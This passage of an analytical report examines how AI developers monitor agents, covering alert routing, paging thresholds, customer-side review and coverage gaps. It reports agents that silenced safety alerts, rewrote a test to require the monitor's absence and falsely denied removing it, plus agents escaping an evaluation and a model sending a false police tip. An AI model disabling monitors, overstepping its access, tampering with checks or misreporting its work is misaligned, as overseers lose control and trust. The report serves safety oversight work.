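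The table shows these arrangements as of late October 2026, except for the Anthropic row, which describes mid-July, and the Google DeepMind row, which describes June. The OpenAI rows rely mainly on Diario TI's and NDTV Profit's accounts of OpenAI's October post.

| Setting | What the monitor covers | Who hears of an alarm | What can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, frontier training | Every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Security and training staff, at any hour | Staff, or an automatic pause for some critical alerts |
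| OpenAI, evaluations and most other internal work | Every evaluation and every environment with tools for those models, and most work by somewhat weaker ones | Staff, in working hours | Staff, or an automatic pause for some critical alerts |
| OpenAI, internal use of Codex | All traffic | Nobody straight away | A separate reviewer that can block actions |
| OpenAI, customers' agents | Use of tools by models with the strongest hacking abilities | The customer | An automatic halt, for some types of request |
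| Anthropic, internal use | Stored records, some of them only by sample | Staff, days later | Nothing at the time |
| Google DeepMind, coding agents | About a million tasks, through a prototype | Staff, afterwards | Nothing at the time |

### Training runs can wake someone

Frontier training is the only work for which OpenAI's system can send an urgent alert, at any hour, to whoever is on call. Top-priority alerts usually reach people within 15 minutes. When a model in training got onto the internet through DNS in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation.

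OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects all the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop the run. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

Paging people at all hours fits training well. OpenAI depends more on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it is less certain how a new model will behave. The number of alarms can also be manageable. In the hypothetical training run of a million trajectories, two stages of screening left about 33 alarms for people to review. If the run lasted a month, they would get roughly one page a day, and nearly a quarter of the alarms would be real.

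Alarms in training are also useful in aggregate. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misconduct during a run and uses the trend when deciding whether to continue or change the run. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 trajectories, give or take 60. If a new way of cheating spread to 1% of trajectories, the count would rise by nearly 800, and staff would notice without reading individual alarms. If it appeared in only one trajectory in 100,000, the count would rise by about one, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

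False alarms do little damage to the training itself. When a sample triggers a monitor, OpenAI keeps the sample in the run and leaves its reward unchanged, because a penalty might teach the model to hide its misconduct. Anthropic has a separate monitor that looks for reward hacking in training data, and Diario TI reports that the company doesn't train its models against this monitor. A developer that only counts flags can therefore set a much looser threshold than a developer that pages people about them.

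### Alerts that wait for office hours

For evaluations and most other internal work, OpenAI's system pages people only during working hours. The company says false alarms make it impractical to page people around the clock for everything.

This rule applies to the kind of work that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents escaped during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, where OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running. In OpenAI's replay, the new monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. But suppose working hours are nine to five, Monday to Friday. An alert that arrives at a random time would then have a 76% chance of coming when nobody is on duty, and such alerts would wait 20 hours on average. About one alert in five would arrive between Friday evening and early Sunday morning and wait more than 30 hours. An automatic pause might still stop the agents in time,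 if that kind of alert triggers one.

False alarms are a good reason to be strict about waking people, but a company can be strict by raising the threshold at night instead of turning pages off. Suppose one in 100,000 of INTERNAL's trajectories is critical, such as an agent escaping its test environment. That makes about ten critical cases a year, eight of them outside working hours. If the example monitor detects them as well as it does other misconduct, these are the results:

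| False-positive rate for pages | False pages outside working hours, per year | Critical cases that page someone, of about 8 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 790 | 4.8 |
| 0.01% | 79 | 2.9 |
| 0.001% | 8 | 1.4 |

Nobody would put up with 790 false pages a year. At 0.01%, the person on call would get about three pages every two weeks, and one in 29 would be real. If a page counts as 50 reviews, as in the earlier example, paging is worthwhile on average when catching a real case early prevents harm equivalent to at least 1,400 or so reviews, or some 930 hours of reviewers' time. A break-in at another company probably does more harm than that.

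The argument weakens as traffic grows. With a hundred times INTERNAL's traffic, the same setting would produce 7,900 false pages a year, too many for one person to answer. OpenAI may be in that position. If so, limiting pages to working hours is a compromise made because staff are limited, since an agent can do just as much harm outside those hours.

### Codex and the agents that switched off their monitors

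The arrangement for Codex is the hardest to justify given the stakes. OpenAI counts internal deployments among its riskiest workloads, and its system reads all internal Codex traffic but doesn't page anyone about its alarms. Instead, reviewers later compare reports across cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns. This helps OpenAI learn how its agents misbehave, but it won't interrupt an agent in the middle of something harmful.

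As another safeguard, OpenAI requires Auto-Review, a tool that can block actions, for all internal Codex use. Blocking reduces the harm when nobody reads an alarm in time, as long as Auto-Review recognises the harmful action.

Two episodes that OpenAI disclosed in October show how that can go wrong (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). In the first, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from feedback in a Slack channel, without posting any messages there. When the monitor for this work stalled, the agent first decided that the ban on posting didn't cover safety alerts, then reversed that decision and ordered a second agent to suppress them. The second agent emptied the lists of people who receive alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received alerts about them.

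In the second episode, a user asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from existing code. Although another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, it passed the job to a helper with a looser instruction. Both it and the helper treated the looser wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked directly whether the agent had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

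OpenAI rated neither case P0, its highest severity and the only one that pages its security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. The severity rating therefore works as a further threshold, so misconduct that a monitor catches can still take time to reach a person. Neither agent was attacking anything, which may explain the lower ratings. But switching off a monitor also lets through whatever it would later have caught. If an agent silenced alerts for a tenth of INTERNAL's traffic, misses would rise from four a week to between five and six and stay there until someone noticed.

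The second episode also weakens the argument that an employee working with an agent can act as its reviewer, since this user asked the right question and got a false answer. OpenAI has since specifically instructed Auto-Review to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case (a structured argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. It does not yet have a satisfying explanation for why the agents did this.

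Outside reviewers have focused on whether traffic reaches the monitor. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood Research estimated that only 75% to 94% of traffic qualified for monitoring among OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable. If the remaining traffic were equally risky, a monitor that caught 80% of bad trajectories in the traffic it covered would catch 60% to 75% of all bad trajectories. The estimate predates OpenAI's expansion of the system. In November, OpenAI said it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

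*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) also lists coverage first among six claims that outside evaluators should test. It recommends that evaluators work inside the developer, where they can check such claims directly. Direct checks matter for repairs too. METR first relayed OpenAI's statement that it had fixed every fault the reviewers found, then corrected this a week later because one repair was still under way. METR hasn't tested the repairs itself.

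### Pausing when nobody answers

OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. At present, the agent keeps running while an alert waits for review, except when the alert is a type that triggers an automatic pause.

This would help most at night and at weekends. With no one on call and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, INTERNAL would have 79 false alarms a year outside working hours. Each would hold up a task for about 20 hours, delaying around 1,500 hours of work a year in total. That is tolerable if each pause affects one agent's task. It would be much worse if a pause stopped a whole training run for a weekend, but training already has people on call who can dismiss a false alarm.

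A pause can only follow an alert, so the time between checks matters too. For internal Codex use and frontier training, the reviewer model reads an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With both changes, an agent that began misbehaving just after a check could continue for about an hour, plus the time the later layers need to investigate. That is much shorter than a weekend, but an agent can copy a password file in seconds. The pause wouldn't have helped in the two October episodes unless OpenAI had rated them as critical.

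### Review after the fact at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that human review of internal use ran days behind. It concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards.

A Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. Faster reviewers might not have helped, because there may have been no alarm for them to review. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which reduces the harm a missed case can do there.

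Google DeepMind chooses between delayed and immediate responses based on the possible harm. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) propose reviewing low-risk, reversible actions after a delay and blocking especially dangerous ones, such as major cyberattacks, before they happen. This follows the same reasoning as the cost rule. Shah and Flynn measure the system by the share of traffic it monitors, the share of misaligned behaviour it catches and the time it takes to respond. None of these measures counts false alarms directly, though many false alarms would slow the response.

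The company's prototype has reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks and passes what it finds to people. Most flagged events came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or were too eager to reach the user's goal, not from hostile intent. Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the monitor is for. Suppose that 12 of INTERNAL's 16 real alarms a week were misunderstandings. Precision would be 7.4% for a team that wants to prevent damage, but only 1.9% for one looking for deliberate sabotage. An agent that deletes a database by mistake does the same damage as one that does it deliberately, so a team responsible for the database should count both.

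The finding describes the events the monitor flagged, which may differ from the ones it missed. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, warns in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) that oversight breaks down if a monitor won't report failures because it is protecting another AI. A monitor with that fault would still flag honest mistakes, so its alarms would look reassuring. Careful agents might also hide deliberate misconduct better than their mistakes. Google DeepMind has used what it learned to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The monitor can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion as they arise. Diario TI found no published outside review of the company's system.

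### Handing the alarms to customers

OpenAI's monitor for customers reads the model's reasoning and actions, much as the internal one does. When an agent does something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data, the monitor checks whether the action follows the user's instructions. But OpenAI doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers. Depending on the type of request, the system can halt the conversation, and customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff.

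Two businesses with the same model and the same kind of agent can have quite different protection, because coverage depends on how each customer's software connects to the model. The monitor covers the newer of OpenAI's two main interfaces, the Responses API, but not the older one, Chat Completions, where other safety checks still apply. Even on the Responses API, the monitor can halt a conversation only if the software uses certain features that let OpenAI recognise the next request as part of the same conversation.

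The arrangement replaces OpenAI's *B* in the budget constraint with the number of reviews its customers can do. Suppose CONSUMER's 50 million weekly trajectories came from 10,000 businesses, with 5,000 from each. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor would raise 50,000 false alarms and 300 real ones a week, about 25 times what OpenAI's own reviewers could read. Each customer would have only about five alarms a week to review.

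The customers' alarms would include 300 real cases, compared with 126 for the company's reviewers at the threshold that fits their budget. But each customer would see a real alarm only about once every 33 weeks, after about 167 false ones, and might naturally stop looking. The customers would find more cases than the company only if over 42% of them read their alarms as carefully as its reviewers would. At 40 minutes per alarm, reviewing all the alarms would take the customers about 33,500 hours a week.

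Customers have a big advantage in reviewing alarms because they know what the agent was supposed to do. An outside reviewer may be unable to tell whether an agent had permission to delete a set of files, while the person who assigned the task can tell immediately. The customer also bears much of the harm from a missed problem. Customer review therefore suits agents that might damage the customer's own systems, provided the customer has people to read the alerts. It works poorly when the victim is someone else, as in an attack on another company, because the customer then has less reason to look.

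Customers are also badly placed to notice a pattern. If one flaw in a model causes a single failure at each of 30 businesses, they may all dismiss it as a fluke. OpenAI could count the alerts in each category, but a count alone wouldn't show whether the failures had the same cause.

OpenAI's monitor determines how many alarms there are, but its customers review them, so extra false alarms mostly add to the customers' work. An operator in that position has less incentive to avoid false alarms and could set its threshold too low, since its own review budget no longer limits it. It would be hurt if halted conversations drove customers away, but probably much less if customers ignored their alerts.

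### What a reviewer can see

The alert contains little evidence. The first message gives only an identification number, which the customer's software uses to fetch the details. These include the numbers of the affected request and response and sometimes a reason, given as a category without a transcript or full investigation report. The customer then has to find the agent's work in its own records, and a business that keeps no such records has almost nothing to review.

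Some customers choose an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. For these customers, the reason in an alert may be blank, and the monitor may have less context.

Short context makes some misconduct much harder to detect. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety checks for customers with zero data retention are applied to each interaction separately, although some serious risks appear only across several. A user who splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts could pass every check.

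OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across related interactions without letting staff read them. The content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) explains that when the automated system finds a possible risk, OpenAI receives a limited signal naming the type of activity. Customers can investigate with their own records and share details if they want to appeal. The system looks for misuse, so it doesn't replace a monitor that checks whether the model itself is misbehaving.

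Restrictions on human review also make error rates harder to measure. Suppose a monitor halts 100 conversations, 70 of them legitimate. If half of those 70 customers appeal, the company learns of 35 false alarms but can't tell which of the other 65 halts were correct. It also can't read a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how much misuse the monitor missed. It has to rely on staged cases, or on traffic from customers who allow review and may use the model differently. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse without looking at your data* pointed out that OpenAI gave few details of how it would handle false positives when it previewed the system in August. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, warns that abuse detection may be less accurate when people don't review what it flags.

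Developers disagree about how much content they need to keep. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to keep the case and the vendor to keep the alert. In Gogia's view, zero retention moves the work of gathering evidence to the customer without reducing it.

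Privacy is a convincing reason to leave the review to customers who have chosen zero retention, which may be the only acceptable way for a hospital to use the model. Privacy is a weaker reason when customers already let OpenAI keep their data and review it for abuse. In those cases, the cost of reviewing so much traffic is probably also a reason, and OpenAI could offer to review the most serious alerts for customers who agree.

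### Classifiers that block without a reviewer

In consumer chat, developers can avoid the review queue by letting a classifier block answers automatically. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes misuse classifiers of this kind built by Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These classifiers judge exchanges or prompts, not the model's chain of thought.

Blocking an answer takes no reviewer time, so the false-positive rate is limited by how many interruptions users will accept rather than by review capacity. If such a classifier wrongly blocked one harmless conversation in 1,000 at CONSUMER, it would interrupt 50,000 a week. Many of those users could rephrase the question. A halted agent can't recover so easily, so the same rate can be acceptable for a chat and far too high for an agent.

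The false-positive rate of a misuse classifier also can't be used to estimate that of a reasoning monitor. A chemistry student's question may trigger a classifier that screens for weapons, while a monitor for deception would not flag the model's reasoning about it. A model might also answer a harmless question while planning to mislead the user, which a classifier that reads only the question cannot detect. A company that wants to monitor reasoning in its chat product has to measure the monitor's false-positive rate on that reasoning.
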